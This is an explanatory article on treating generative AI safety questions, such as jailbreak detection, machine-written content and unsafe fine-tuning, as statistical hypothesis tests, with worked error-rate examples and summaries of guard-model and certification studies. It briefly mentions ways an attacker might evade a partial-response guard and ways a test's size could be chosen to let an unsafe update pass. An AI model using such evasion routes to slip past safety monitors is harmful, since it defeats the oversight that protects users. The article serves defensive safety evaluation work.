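# Generative AI Safety Questions as Binary Hypothesis Tests: How It Is Done and What It Leaves Out

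## Hypothesis tests in signal processing and the proposal to use them for AI safety

A hypothesis test is a rule for choosing between two explanations for a set of data. Radar engineers have used such tests since the 1940s to decide whether an echo comes from an aircraft or is just noise, and doctors use them to decide whether a blood sample indicates a disease. In February 2025 Pin-Yu Chen, a research scientist at IBM, proposed that many safety problems of generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request) take the same form. For example, a company that runs such a system may want to know whether a request is an attempt to get past its safeguards, and a teacher may want to know whether a machine wrote an essay. Each question has two possible answers, data that bear on it, and two ways to get it wrong.

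Signal processing, the branch of engineering that extracts information from noisy measurements, has a well-developed theory of such decisions. How much of this theory applies to open-ended text and images depends on its assumptions, so this section explains the theory before turning to Chen's proposal.

### The parts of a binary test

The textbook example is a radar receiver that must decide whether a target is present. In *Introduction to Detection Theory*, Nowak (2011) models the receiver's measurement as following a probability distribution p0 if there is no target and a different distribution, p1, if there is one. The receiver must decide from a single measurement which distribution produced it.

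The null hypothesis, H0, is "no target". The test keeps this default unless the evidence against it is strong. The alternative hypothesis, H1, is "target present", which the engineer built the test to detect. The receiver reduces its measurement to a single number, the test statistic, and compares that number with a threshold. If the statistic exceeds the threshold, the test flags the case, meaning it decides for H1. Otherwise it keeps H0.

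Such a rule can flag a case in which H0 is true (a false positive, or Type I error) or pass a case in which H1 is true (a miss, or Type II error). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of H0 cases that the test flags, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of H1 cases that it flags. The miss rate is one minus the TPR. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Neyman-Pearson testing. Signal detection* (2018) lists the main names that other fields use for these rates: probability of detection, sensitivity or recall for the TPR, and probability of false alarm for the FPR. Neither rate gives the share of flags that are correct, because that share also depends on how common H1 cases are.

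Suppose, as a running example, that the statistic is a single reading x. With noise alone, x has a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. A signal raises the mean to 2 and leaves the variance unchanged. The two curves overlap, so every threshold misses some signals or flags some noise, and usually does both.

| Threshold on x | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 98% |
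| 1.00 | 16% | 84% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 64% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 37% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 14% |

Plotting the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, a name that comes from wartime radar. Course notes from Linköping University (2005) describe two lines that bound the useful part of the plot. The lower one is the diagonal, which is the result of guessing, since flagging a random 10% of cases flags 10% of the noise and 10% of the signals. Any test that makes sensible use of the data lies above the diagonal. The upper one is a curve that no test can cross.

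Researchers often summarize the whole curve by the area beneath it, the AUROC. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen H1 case scores higher than a randomly chosen H0 case. TU Berlin's *Neyman-Pearson and the ROC* gives this interpretation for the likelihood ratio, and it holds for other statistics too. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In the example, the difference between a signal reading and an independent noise reading is normal with mean 2 and variance 2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, which equals the chance that a standard normal variable lies below 2/√2 (about 1.41), or 0.92.

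A detector with an AUROC of 0.92 can still miss 63% of signals at a threshold of 2.33, where its FPR is 1%. The AUROC is the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 100%, so performance at FPRs below 1%, a hundredth of that range, has almost no effect on it. That small range matters most for a service that receives a million legitimate prompts a day, because an FPR of 16% would wrongly flag about 160,000 of them daily, and an FPR of 1% would still flag 10,000. A TPR at a stated, low FPR is therefore more informative for safety work than an AUROC, and the two measures can rank detectors differently when the detectors' ROC curves cross.

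More data helps, and the normal case allows an exact statement of how much. Nowak (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson Detectors*, derives the TPR for n independent readings with a signal of strength μ and noise of variance σ²:

TPR = Q( Q⁻¹(FPR) − √(nμ²/σ²) )

Here Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z, and Q⁻¹ is its inverse. The square root is the signal-to-noise ratio. With one reading, μ = 2 and σ = 1, an FPR of 1% gives a TPR of Q(2.33 − 2), the 37% in the table. With four readings, the square root doubles to 4 and the TPR rises to 95%. The formula requires independent readings. A radar can often take more readings, but a filter that receives one short prompt has only that prompt, and the words of a longer text depend heavily on one another.

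### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

In the example the test flags large values of x, but a designer could choose any set of readings to flag, and many different sets have an FPR of exactly 1%. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, noticed that the false positive rate alone is not enough to choose among them. Flagging a small enough set makes false positives rare. Sets with the same FPR differ in how many H1 cases they catch, and the sensible choice is the set that catches the most.

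Their solution uses the likelihood ratio, p1(x)/p0(x), which is how many times as probable the observed data are under H1 as under H0. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the test that flags a case when its likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold has the highest TPR of all tests with the same FPR.

Brown (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson Part 1*, explains the idea with a shopper who wants as many calories as possible on a fixed budget. The shopper ranks the items by calories per dollar and buys from the top of the list until the money is gone. The allowed FPR corresponds to the budget. Flagging a possible observation adds its probability under H0 to the FPR and its probability under H1 to the true positive rate, so the designer ranks observations by the ratio of their probability under H1 to their probability under H0 and flags from the top until the FPR reaches its limit.

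The proof compares the likelihood ratio test with any other test that has the same FPR. The two tests differ only in region A, which only the likelihood ratio test flags, and region B, which only the other test flags. Since the FPRs are equal, H0 cases fall into A exactly as often as into B. If γ is the threshold, p1 is more than γ times p0 everywhere in A and at most γ times p0 everywhere in B. H1 cases must therefore fall into A at least as often as into B, so the other test cannot have a higher TPR.

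For the two bell curves, the likelihood ratio is e^(2x−2). It rises with x, so a threshold on x is equivalent to a threshold on the likelihood ratio. A threshold of x = 2.33 corresponds to a ratio of about 14. No other test on the single reading can catch more than 37% of the signals at an FPR of 1%. A test that flags readings above 2.58 or below −2.58 also has an FPR of 1%, but it catches only 28% of the signals. Half of its false positives are large negative readings, which a signal of mean 2 almost never produces.

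Neyman and Pearson gave an example in which the inferior test was one that statisticians had probably often used. The task is to decide from five readings whether a normal distribution with a known mean has a larger standard deviation than assumed. They fixed the FPR at 1% and supposed that the true standard deviation was twice the assumed one. The best test, which uses deviations from the known mean, misses 42% of such cases. A test based on the ordinary sample variance, which uses deviations from the mean of the five readings, misses 49%.

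The lemma appeals to engineers because it does not require them to know how often targets appear or to assign a loss to each kind of error. A designer who has both pieces of information can compute the threshold that minimizes expected loss. Nowak shows that the result is still a likelihood ratio test, so only the threshold differs. Without this information, a designer can still set the threshold by choosing a tolerable FPR. Many radar receivers do this by continually adjusting the threshold to keep the false alarm rate constant, which is why TU Berlin describes them as Neyman-Pearson tests.

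The lemma requires p0 and p1 themselves. Without them, the ratio cannot be computed and the optimality result does not apply.

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand had doubted that any test based on probabilities could be reliable. Neyman and Pearson agreed that no such test could by itself provide valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis was true or false. They offered instead a rule of behaviour that, over many cases, would reject a true H0 no more than, say, once in a hundred times. The mathematics did not determine how to weigh the two errors, so they left that to the investigator. They recalled Laplace's question of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict, where the answer depends on whether the penalty is death or a fine and on the danger from criminals who go free.

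### Hypotheses that cover many distributions

So far each hypothesis has been simple, meaning that it specifies exactly one distribution. A composite hypothesis covers many possible distributions. Most practical hypotheses are composite because the engineer seldom knows in advance how strong a signal will be.

An unknown signal parameter does not always prevent the designer from finding the best test. *Composite Hypothesis Testing* (Nowak, 2010) considers a signal whose mean μ is positive but otherwise unknown. The likelihood ratio rises with x for every positive μ, so flagging large x is the best test against all of these alternatives, and is called uniformly most powerful. The designer can fix the FPR exactly because p0 is still a single distribution. The TPR remains unknown because each μ has its own ROC curve and the designer does not know which one applies.

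If the signal may also be negative, no single test is best. The one-sided test from the example detects 37% of signals with mean 2 but fewer than one in 100,000 with mean −2. The two-sided test detects 28% of either. The better choice depends on which signals will occur, and the lemma cannot be used to settle it. Engineers then use reasonable substitutes. The generalized likelihood ratio test compares the best-fitting distribution in H1 with the best-fitting one in H0. The Bayes factor compares averages over the two families, using weights that the designer must supply. In Nowak's two-sided example, both substitutes lead to the same sensible rule of flagging readings far from zero. Neither is guaranteed to be the best test in general.

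A composite H0 causes a further difficulty, because an FPR that holds for one distribution in the family may not hold for another. Neyman and Pearson dealt with this by looking for regions whose probability is the same under every distribution in H0. The t-test for a mean uses such a region, so its FPR is correct whatever the unknown variance is. Finding such a region requires a precise mathematical description of the family, and this requirement is important when H0 becomes "this prompt is legitimate".

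### What Chen proposed

The systems are mostly language models and image generators. A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Since the draw is usually random, one prompt can produce many different replies. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps, guided by a written description, until a picture is left. Developers train most public models to decline dangerous requests, which is part of what the field calls alignment. They often add separate filters as well. A jailbreak is a prompt written to defeat these safeguards.

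Chen (2025) defined computational safety as "a set of safety problems that can be formulated as hypothesis testing problems" in *Computational Safety for Generative AI*, a short talk given that April. The definition selects problems by their form and does not mention harm. It excludes any safety question that cannot be framed as a choice between two hypotheses.

Chen sorts the problems by where they arise. In Chen (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Safety Risks for Generative AI*, a set of workshop slides from October of that year, the workflow of a generative system has an input, a model and an output. The input comprises the user's query with its surrounding context, any worked examples supplied along with it, and the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. Under the model come its ways of reasoning and any changes to it, such as fine-tuning, which is further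 training of a finished model on new data. The output may be text, code, images, video or audio, and it also includes actions, as when a model calls another program or works alongside other models. The slides then list six problems with their hypotheses:

| Problem | Alternative hypothesis (H1) | Null hypothesis (H0) |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The input attempts to bypass safety guardrails | The input is legitimate |
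| AI-generated content | A machine generated the sample | The sample is real |
| Model fine-tuning | The update compromises safety alignment | The update is legitimate |
| Watermark | The sample carries a watermark | The sample carries no watermark |
| Membership inference | The model's training included this data sample | The training did not include it |
| Data contamination | The model's training included this dataset | The training did not include it |

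A watermark is a statistical pattern that a generator embeds in its content so that the holder of a key can detect it later. Membership inference concerns a single item, such as one person's medical record, while contamination concerns a whole collection, such as a set of exam questions that a developer later uses to grade the same model.

In the April talk, Chen assigned jailbreaks to the input, unsafe updates to the model and deepfakes to the output. By the same logic, watermarks go with the output, and the two questions about training data go with the model. Every row ends in the same kind of decision, but the object being tested differs. In one row it is a piece of text, and in another it is a change to billions of numerical weights.

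### What is new compared with classical detection

Chen distinguishes this proposal from classical uses of hypothesis tests, such as radar. In classical work, as Chen described it, the tester asks whether two distributions are the same, or whether a mean or variance has shifted from a reference. Safety questions lack such a reference because the true answer depends on how an operator deploys the model, who is using it and in which region. A question about lethal drug doses may be routine on a hospital's internal system and alarming in an app for teenagers. Chen concluded that the hypotheses "cannot be predefined" and added that defining them mathematically and precisely is very difficult. The October slides include only the second, milder claim.

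Something else must then determine which hypothesis is true, and in Chen's account this is usually another language model acting as a judge. More generally, a judge function is the rule, model or person whose verdict is used in place of the true answer when someone builds or scores a test. How reliable these judges are is a separate question.

This concession goes further than calling the hypotheses composite. With a composite hypothesis, the designer does not know which member of a family of distributions applies but can write the family down, as the generalized likelihood ratio and the Bayes factor both require. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of all jailbreak prompts, including those not yet invented. The Neyman-Pearson lemma therefore does not apply to jailbreak detection as it stands, and we have no basis for calling a detector that thresholds some convenient score the best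 possible one.

Error rates can still be measured from examples. A developer can collect a thousand legitimate prompts and set the threshold so that the detector flags ten of them, which gives an FPR of 1% on those prompts and on others like them. This guarantee depends on the sample, whereas in the radar case it depended on a formula for the noise, and it weakens as soon as users start to write differently.

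Chen's point about context also fits some rows of the table better than others. Whether a prompt is a jailbreak, or whether an update has made a model unsafe, depends partly on judgment and policy. But whether a particular record was in the training data is a matter of fact, as is whether a machine wrote a text, at least in clear cases. These facts may be hard to establish from outside, but they do not change with the country or the customer, so no judge is needed to decide what the right answer would be. The obstacle in these problems is an unknown distribution, which is already familiar to engineers.

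### Why frame safety this way

Chen's main reason for the proposal is that existing work can be reused. According to the October slides, the models and some of the risks are new, "but we don't need to build AI safety guardrails from scratch". Chen supports this by comparing older machine learning with generative AI. Researchers spent years on adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make an image classifier fail, and Chen treats problematic prompts as their counterpart. Corrupted training data in the older systems corresponds to contaminated data and malicious instructions in the new ones. The old question of how a classifier behaves on data unlike its training set corresponds to alignment.

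A second motive came up in the talk, where Chen observed that people at a safety workshop will give widely different answers when asked what they mean by safety. A common form would at least let them compare results.

Almost any yes-or-no question about data can be written as H0 against H1, so the fact that these six problems can take this form is little evidence that the old methods will work on them. The case for reuse has to be made separately for each method. Chen's leading example is sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a result changes when an input is slightly disturbed. According to the talk, the result changes more for jailbreak prompts than for harmless ones, and a detector can use this difference as its statistic. That is an empirical finding about certain prompts and certain models, and it does not follow from the lemma.

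*Computational Safety for Generative AI* first appeared with the subtitle *A Signal Processing Perspective*. In 2026 the machine learning conference ICML listed it for a workshop with the subtitle *A Hypothesis Testing Approach*, although the abstract still describes the framework "through the lens of signal processing theory and methods". The paper works through two categories in detail, malicious prompts on the input side and AI-generated content on the output side. ICML (2026) announced the workshop, on hypothesis testing and scheduled for Seoul that July, as a meeting place for theorists of testing and people who apply it. The topics included membership inference, problems involving language models, and impossibility results.

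The original subtitle reappeared in *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (Chen, 2026), an IEEE Signal Processing Society webinar scheduled for 21 October. Its programme also included red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Red-teaming can supply H1 cases for testing a detector, but it is not itself a choice between two hypotheses, so the research under this name is already somewhat broader than the definition.

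## Stating the question: what is tested and which answer is the default

Someone who tests a chatbot must first decide whether to examine a prompt, a response, the two together (an exchange), a whole conversation, the model itself or a dataset from its training. A radar engineer seldom faces this choice, because the receiver takes a measurement and the hypotheses describe where it came from. The chatbot test's designer must also decide whether H1 describes an event or the breach of a rule, and which hypothesis to keep when the evidence is weak. These decisions come before the choice of a statistic, and each can reverse the verdict on the same data.

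### The unit

The unit being tested can shift within a single problem. Chen's H1 for jailbreaks is that the input attempts to bypass safety guardrails, which is a claim about the prompt. But the judge function Chen uses to decide which hypothesis is true takes both the prompt and the response and returns 1 when the prompt made the model behave harmfully. A failed attempt therefore fits H1 as worded, but the judge assigns it to H0. If a developer scored a detector against this judge, every failed attempt that the detector flagged would count as a false positive.

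Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measured how far the two readings differ. They took 6,000 prompts from four public collections that label each prompt malicious or benign, and gave each one to seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then judged whether each response complied with a malicious intent. After dropping 56 exchanges for which the judge gave no clear label, they had 41,944.

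The collections label 53% of the prompts malicious, but the judge found harmful responses in 1,535 exchanges, or 3.66%. The prompt label and the response label agree in 50.46% of exchanges. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is 0.06.

Judge error does not explain this gap. Two people labelled 1,050 of the exchanges, 150 for each model. They agreed with each other on 92.6%, and the judge agreed with one of them on 95.4% and with the other on 92.6%. The two people agreed with the prompt labels on only 57% and 61%, and the judge on 63%. The number of harmful responses is less certain, since one person found 161, the other 103 and the judge 163. By the judge's count, 15.5% of the responses in the sample are harmful, a far higher share than in the corpus, so the judge's agreement with people may not hold for the corpus as a whole.

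The figure of 50.46% depends heavily on how many malicious prompts the researchers included. The published totals imply that roughly 1,490 of the 1,535 harmful responses followed a prompt labelled malicious. As a test for harmful exchanges, the prompt label has a true positive rate of about 97% and a false positive rate of about 51%. If only 1% of the prompts had been malicious and the models had behaved the same way, the two labels would have agreed about 99% of the time. At least 93% of the responses to malicious-labelled prompts were safe, a result that depends less on the mix of prompts.

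Only 520 of the 3,178 malicious prompts behind that result are plainly harmful instructions. The other 2,658 are prompt injections, which try to make a model abandon its operator's instructions. A model can obey an injection without writing anything harmful, for instance if the injected command is to answer in rhyme. Part of the gap therefore exists because the two labels concern different kinds of misuse, and it would remain even if both labels described the prompt. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the labels differ in meaning, but their agreement figure pools both kinds of prompt.

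Their comparison of models avoids this problem because it uses only the response labels. At least one model gave a harmful response to 509 of the 6,000 prompts. Of these prompts, 159 drew a harmful response from only one model, and 18 drew one from all seven. The share of harmful responses ranged from 1.5% for the larger Qwen model to 6.2% for the largest Gemma model. A label on the prompt alone cannot show these differences between models.

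Prompts that look safe can also lead to harmful responses. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, had people label 1,250 exchanges with two OpenAI models, rating the prompt and the response separately on the same four-level scale. The response was less harmful than the prompt in 61% of cases and more harmful in 3.2%, or 40 cases. In 32 of those 40, the prompt was entirely safe and the model added unrequested harmful detail. A rule that sent only harmful prompts for review would have caught 77% of the harmful responses, and 87% of the exchanges it flagged would have had safe responses. Annotators wrote the prompts to cover the scale evenly, so these percentages do not describe ordinary traffic, but they do show that the 97% in the other corpus does not hold for prompt labels in general.

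A guard model is a classifier placed beside a generative model to flag unsafe content. It can examine a prompt alone or a prompt together with its response. Mishra and colleagues trained five guards on complete exchanges and tested them on 6,998 other exchanges, once with the response and once without it. They chose a separate threshold for each condition.

| Guard | TPR, prompt only | TPR, with response | Precision, prompt only | Precision, with response |
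|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 61.0% | 75.5% | 46.5% | 64.4% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 66.7% | 75.1% | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 85.1% | 87.6% | 7.1% | 74.9% |
| WildGuard | 59.0% | 75.9% | 49.0% | 57.6% |
| LAYA | 61.4% | 71.5% | 47.8% | 60.3% |

Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful. For Llama Guard, the figures correspond to an FPR of about 1% with the response and about 41% without it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to prompt-only classification, because the guards were trained on exchanges but given only half of their usual input. A guard trained on prompts alone might do better, but the researchers did not train one. The results for the other four guards show that the prompt carries useful information, though every guard did better with the response.

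A guard can judge a response before it is complete. The researchers showed each guard the first 10%, 20% and so on of every response and computed the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of TPR. Guessing would score about 0.04. Llama Guard scored 0.05 when shown none of the response, about 0.78 with the first 30% and 0.885 with all of it. At 30%, the five guards had reached about 85–95% of their full-response scores. A service could therefore start to answer and stop if the text turned harmful, although an attacker who knew this could ask for a harmless opening. The researchers did not run such a system from end to end, so how many safe answers it would interrupt is unknown. Their corpus is limited to single questions and to models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, well below the size of the leading systems.

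Each exchange is also only one random draw from the model. A prompt that produces an unsafe reply 1% of the time will usually look safe in a single trial, but a user who submits it 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one unsafe reply if the draws are independent. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) measures how many times a prompt must be submitted to get the first unsafe reply. That number depends on both the prompt and the model, and one observed exchange is weak evidence about it.

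A single exchange is sometimes too small a unit to test. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) labels each reply in light of the user's preceding message, because words that support someone after a bad day may harm someone in acute danger. The scoring scale in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) has a separate level for responses that contain no harmful vocabulary but convey harmful content within the full conversation. A test on isolated responses would miss these harms, however good its statistic was.

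### Facts and norms

Whether a response breaks a usage policy depends on a norm that the operator can rewrite. Suppose that on Monday a company bans advice on picking locks. Some exchanges that belonged to H0 on Sunday now belong to H1, although their text is the same, and error rates measured against the old labels no longer describe how well the detector performs. Whether a machine wrote a text is a matter of fact, so a school that changes its policy on machine-written essays changes only what happens after a flag.

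A designer might try to turn the norm into a fact by writing the rule as a list of observable features. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms*, using invented codes for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each code banned three features, and an item with any of them broke the code. One group of participants said which features were present in an item, and another group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. Each code had 2,000 items, and twenty people in each group labelled each item. The two sets of answers should have matched, since the presence of a banned feature was all that determined a violation.

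People's answers about features implied more violations than people found when they applied the rule itself. The difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and less than 8 for clothing and comments. It remained when the people judging features were told what the features were for. Image and text classifiers trained on the feature labels also found too many violations. For comments, the material closest to chatbot text, only 3.5% of items received significantly different verdicts, so the problem may be smaller there. Still, a developer who trains and scores a filter on feature labels will underestimate its false positive rate as judged by people who apply the rule.

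People also disagree about the norm itself. For *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) collected prompts and responses about seven Southeast Asian cultures and asked annotators to take local tradition and regulation into account. The annotators disagreed about whether criticism of the Thai royal family was safe. The researchers labelled items without a clear majority "sensitive". Because the guards they tested could only answer safe or harmful, the researchers counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful. They reasoned that a model can still answer a delicate question carefully, but a delicate answer may already contain the risky material. This policy is reasonable, but another team could choose a different one and report different error rates for the same guard.

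Of Chen's six problems, four are questions of fact and two combine fact with norm:

| Problem | Unit | What determines the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content | A text, image or recording | How someone produced it |
| Watermark | A text, image or recording | Whether a generator embedded the pattern |
| Membership inference | A data item and a model | What the developer trained on |
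| Data contamination | A dataset and a model | What the developer trained on, plus a convention for partial overlap |
| Jailbreak | A prompt or an exchange | What the sender attempted, and which requests the policy forbids |
| Model fine-tuning | An update to a model | How the model behaves afterwards, and how much harmful behaviour the policy tolerates |

Even the factual problems need some conventions. If a tenth of an exam's questions appeared in the training data, someone must decide whether this counts as using the dataset. After that, the developer's records determine the answer.

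Chen describes hypotheses as mutually exclusive, but in the fine-tuning problem an update can be legitimate (H0) and still compromise safety alignment (H1). Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small models on general question-and-answer collections from which earlier researchers had removed all safety-related questions. Every resulting model complied with substantially more harmful requests than the original, even though the updates had a legitimate purpose. A workable H0 would be that the update leaves the model's safety unchanged.

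### The default

In the bell-curve example, with "no signal" as the default and an FPR of 5%, the threshold is 1.64 and the test misses 36% of signals. If "signal present" is the default and the designer allows the test to miss 5% of signals, the threshold drops to 0.36 and 36% of noise readings count as signals. Both thresholds correspond to points on the same ROC curve. The choice of default determines which error rate the designer limits in advance, and the other rate then follows from the threshold.

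Prompt filters normally take "this prompt is legitimate" as the null hypothesis (H0). A limit on the false positive rate (FPR) then protects people with ordinary requests, who make up most of the traffic, from being wrongly flagged. It offers no protection against jailbreaks, since a filter that flags nothing has an FPR of zero.

A regulator or a cautious developer may prefer to presume that a model is unsafe until data show otherwise. *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies such a test to image classifiers under adversarial attack. It defines risk as the share of all images that the model classifies correctly without the attack but misclassifies under it. H0 is that the model is unsafe, meaning that this risk exceeds a limit α. The test certifies the model if it rejects H0, so a false positive is the certification of an unsafe model. If a model is unsafe, the probability that the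 test certifies it must be at most ζ.

The test attacks n images and counts the k on which the attack succeeds. It then computes a p-value, an upper bound on the probability of so few successes if the risk were above α:

p = min{ exp(−n·h(k/n, α)), e·P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k) }

Here Bin(n, α) is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability α, and e is about 2.718. The function h(a, b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far the observed share lies from the limit. An attacker can also vary settings such as the number of steps, so the procedure searches for the setting with the largest p-value. The model passes if that p-value is at most ζ.

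Feng and colleagues used 1,000 images, a risk limit of 10% and a ζ of 5%. By the formula, a model passes if the worst attack setting succeeds on no more than 80 images. An observed risk of 9% is below the limit, but not by enough to rule out chance. A model with a true risk of 9% is safe by this definition, but it would pass only about 15% of the time even against a single attack setting. The researchers acknowledge that they control only the Type I error and that the procedure can be too conservative, but they consider this acceptable in a first step towards certification.

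In AIhub's interview *Provably safe certification for machine learning models under adversarial attacks* (2025), Feng compared the method to a courtroom trial. Unlike a criminal defendant, the model is presumed guilty, meaning unsafe. The interview also describes the method as a test against any kind of attack, but the theorem is narrower. Each certificate covers one named attack, with any of its listed settings, up to a fixed amount of change to the image. A ζ of 5% limits the share of unsafe models that pass, so it doesn't mean that 95% of certified models are safe. If 900 of 1,000 submitted models are unsafe, up to 45 of them can pass. If all 45 do, along with half of the 100 safe models, 45 of the 95 certificates are wrong.

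Researchers have since applied this default to language models. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) takes as H0 that a model's failure rate is at or above a chosen tolerance, and corrects the test for an automated judge's errors. A false positive can then put an unsafe model into use, and a miss can keep a safe and useful one from the public. *C-SafeGen* (2026) applies a similar presumption to sets of configurations and limits the chance of certifying any unsafe configuration in a set.

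The default is reversed because failing to reject "safe" is not evidence of safety. Halsey (2025) reminds biologists in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that an ordinary p-value can be evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it. *Statistical significance and its critics* points out that Neyman used "accepting" a hypothesis as shorthand for not rejecting it. A test may fail to reject because there is no harm, or because it had little chance of finding any.

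Environmental regulators have met this problem before. *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* explains that people often take a failure to find harm to mean that there are no effects. For field studies, the guidance therefore assumes by default that the pesticide causes harm. Rejecting that assumption requires an equivalence test, in which the data must rule out an effect larger than a stated margin. *The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects* recommends the same approach for genetically modified crops, because it makes those who claim a crop is safe responsible for running experiments large enough to show it.

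Fine-tuning shows what is at stake. Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests, and a developer wants to know whether an update has made it worse. A harmless update leaves the rate at 10%, and a harmful one raises it to 15%. The developer tests each version on its own random set of requests and allows a 5% false positive rate. With the usual default, the update passes unless the data show an increase. With the reversed default, it passes only if the data rule out an increase of 5 percentage points or more. The chances of passing, by the normal approximation, are:

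| Requests per version | Update | Default "safety unchanged" | Default "at least 5 points worse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Harmful | 72% | 5% |
| 100 | Harmless | 95% | 32% |
| 1,000 | Harmful | 4% | 5% |
| 1,000 | Harmless | 95% | 98% |

The default hardly matters with 1,000 requests, but with 100, the usual default passes most harmful updates and the reversed one blocks most harmless updates. A developer who wants the update to pass therefore has a reason to run a small test under the usual default and a large one under the reversed default. The reversed test also requires someone to decide how much extra harm is tolerable, which statistics cannot determine. This margin cannot be zero, because no finite sample can establish that two rates are exactly equal.

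The table assumes that everyone agrees on how to count harmful responses. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 unsafe questions (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026). Whether fine-tuning appeared to damage safety depended on the set of questions and on the automated evaluator. Some models trained on multiple-choice exams answered unsafe questions with a single letter, and one evaluator classified many of these replies as harmful. A test could then reject the hypothesis "safety unchanged" because the model had lost the ability to write a sentence.

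A successful test can certify either one trained copy of a model or the recipe used to train it. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, one copy of a small Llama model complied with 73% of harmful requests and another with 82%. Testing one copy gives evidence about that copy. To certify the recipe, a developer has to treat each run as a single observation, and five runs are a small sample.

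## Finding labels when no ground truth exists

A developer can't test a detector of unsafe text the way an engineer tests a radar detector, by flying an aircraft past it and seeing whether it raises an alarm, because no independent record shows whether a response was unsafe. The developer instead uses the verdict of a judge function as, in Chen's words, "a proxy for the ground-truth hypothesis". A flag counts as a true positive if the judge function also labels the response unsafe, and as a false positive if it does not.

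### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a keyword rule. To estimate how often a model refuses harmful requests, a developer can search its replies for phrases such as "I cannot help". Anyone can read and rerun the rule, but a reply that apologizes and then gives the instructions anyway will also count as a refusal. Chen notes that rules fail when the verdict depends on context or when someone tries to evade them.

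A language model can also act as the judge, taking the policy and the text and returning a verdict. Chen calls this generative hypothesis testing. Such a judge can take context into account, but it may reproduce biases from its training data or invent reasons for its verdict. Models also disagree with one another. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, had five language models label responses about drugs and weapons from a publicly available safety dataset, and any two models disagreed on 10–20% of the responses.

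Guard models, which developers train on examples labelled safe or unsafe, can also serve as judges. Their verdicts depend on who labelled the examples and what policy the labellers had in mind, which may differ from the policy of the company that deploys the model.

Human annotators usually produce the labels that developers use to train and check the other judges. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Several blamed errors on fatigue or on shortcuts. For example, annotators who label a text's sentiment by its keywords instead of reading it carefully can make the same mistakes as a keyword rule.

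### What the error rates measure

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 responses, of which 2% are truly harmful. A judge labels them with a sensitivity (true positive rate) of 90% and a specificity (one minus the false positive rate) of 97%.

| | Judge returns "harmful" | Judge returns "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Truly safe | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 474 | 9,526 | 10,000 |

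The judge labels 4.7% of the responses harmful, more than twice the true share. Most of the excess comes from the 3% of safe responses that it mislabels, because nearly all the responses are safe.

Suppose a developer uses these verdicts to score a perfect detector, one that flags exactly the 200 harmful responses. The judge labeled 474 responses harmful, including 180 of those 200, so the detector's reported TPR is 38%. Its reported FPR is 0.2%. A detector that copied the judge, mistakes included, would have a reported TPR of 100% and an FPR of zero, because these rates measure agreement with the judge. A developer who picks the detector with the best scores may therefore be picking the one that best reproduces the judge's errors. This is more likely if the detector and the judge were trained on the same labels.

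### Correcting for the judge's errors

A developer who knows the judge's error rates can still recover the true share of harmful responses. Let θ be the true share, p the share that the judge reports, s its sensitivity and c its specificity. The judge's positive verdicts are the harmful responses it catches plus the safe ones it gets wrong:

p = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

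In the example, this is (0.0474 − 0.03) / 0.87, or 2%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language-model judges. The formula corrects only the total. It does not correct the labels used to score a detector, because it cannot identify which 294 of the 474 verdicts are wrong.

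The formula makes three assumptions. The judge must do better than chance; otherwise the denominator is zero or negative. Its sensitivity and specificity must be the same on the responses being measured as on the calibration set, the examples people labeled to check the judge. The human labels must also be correct.

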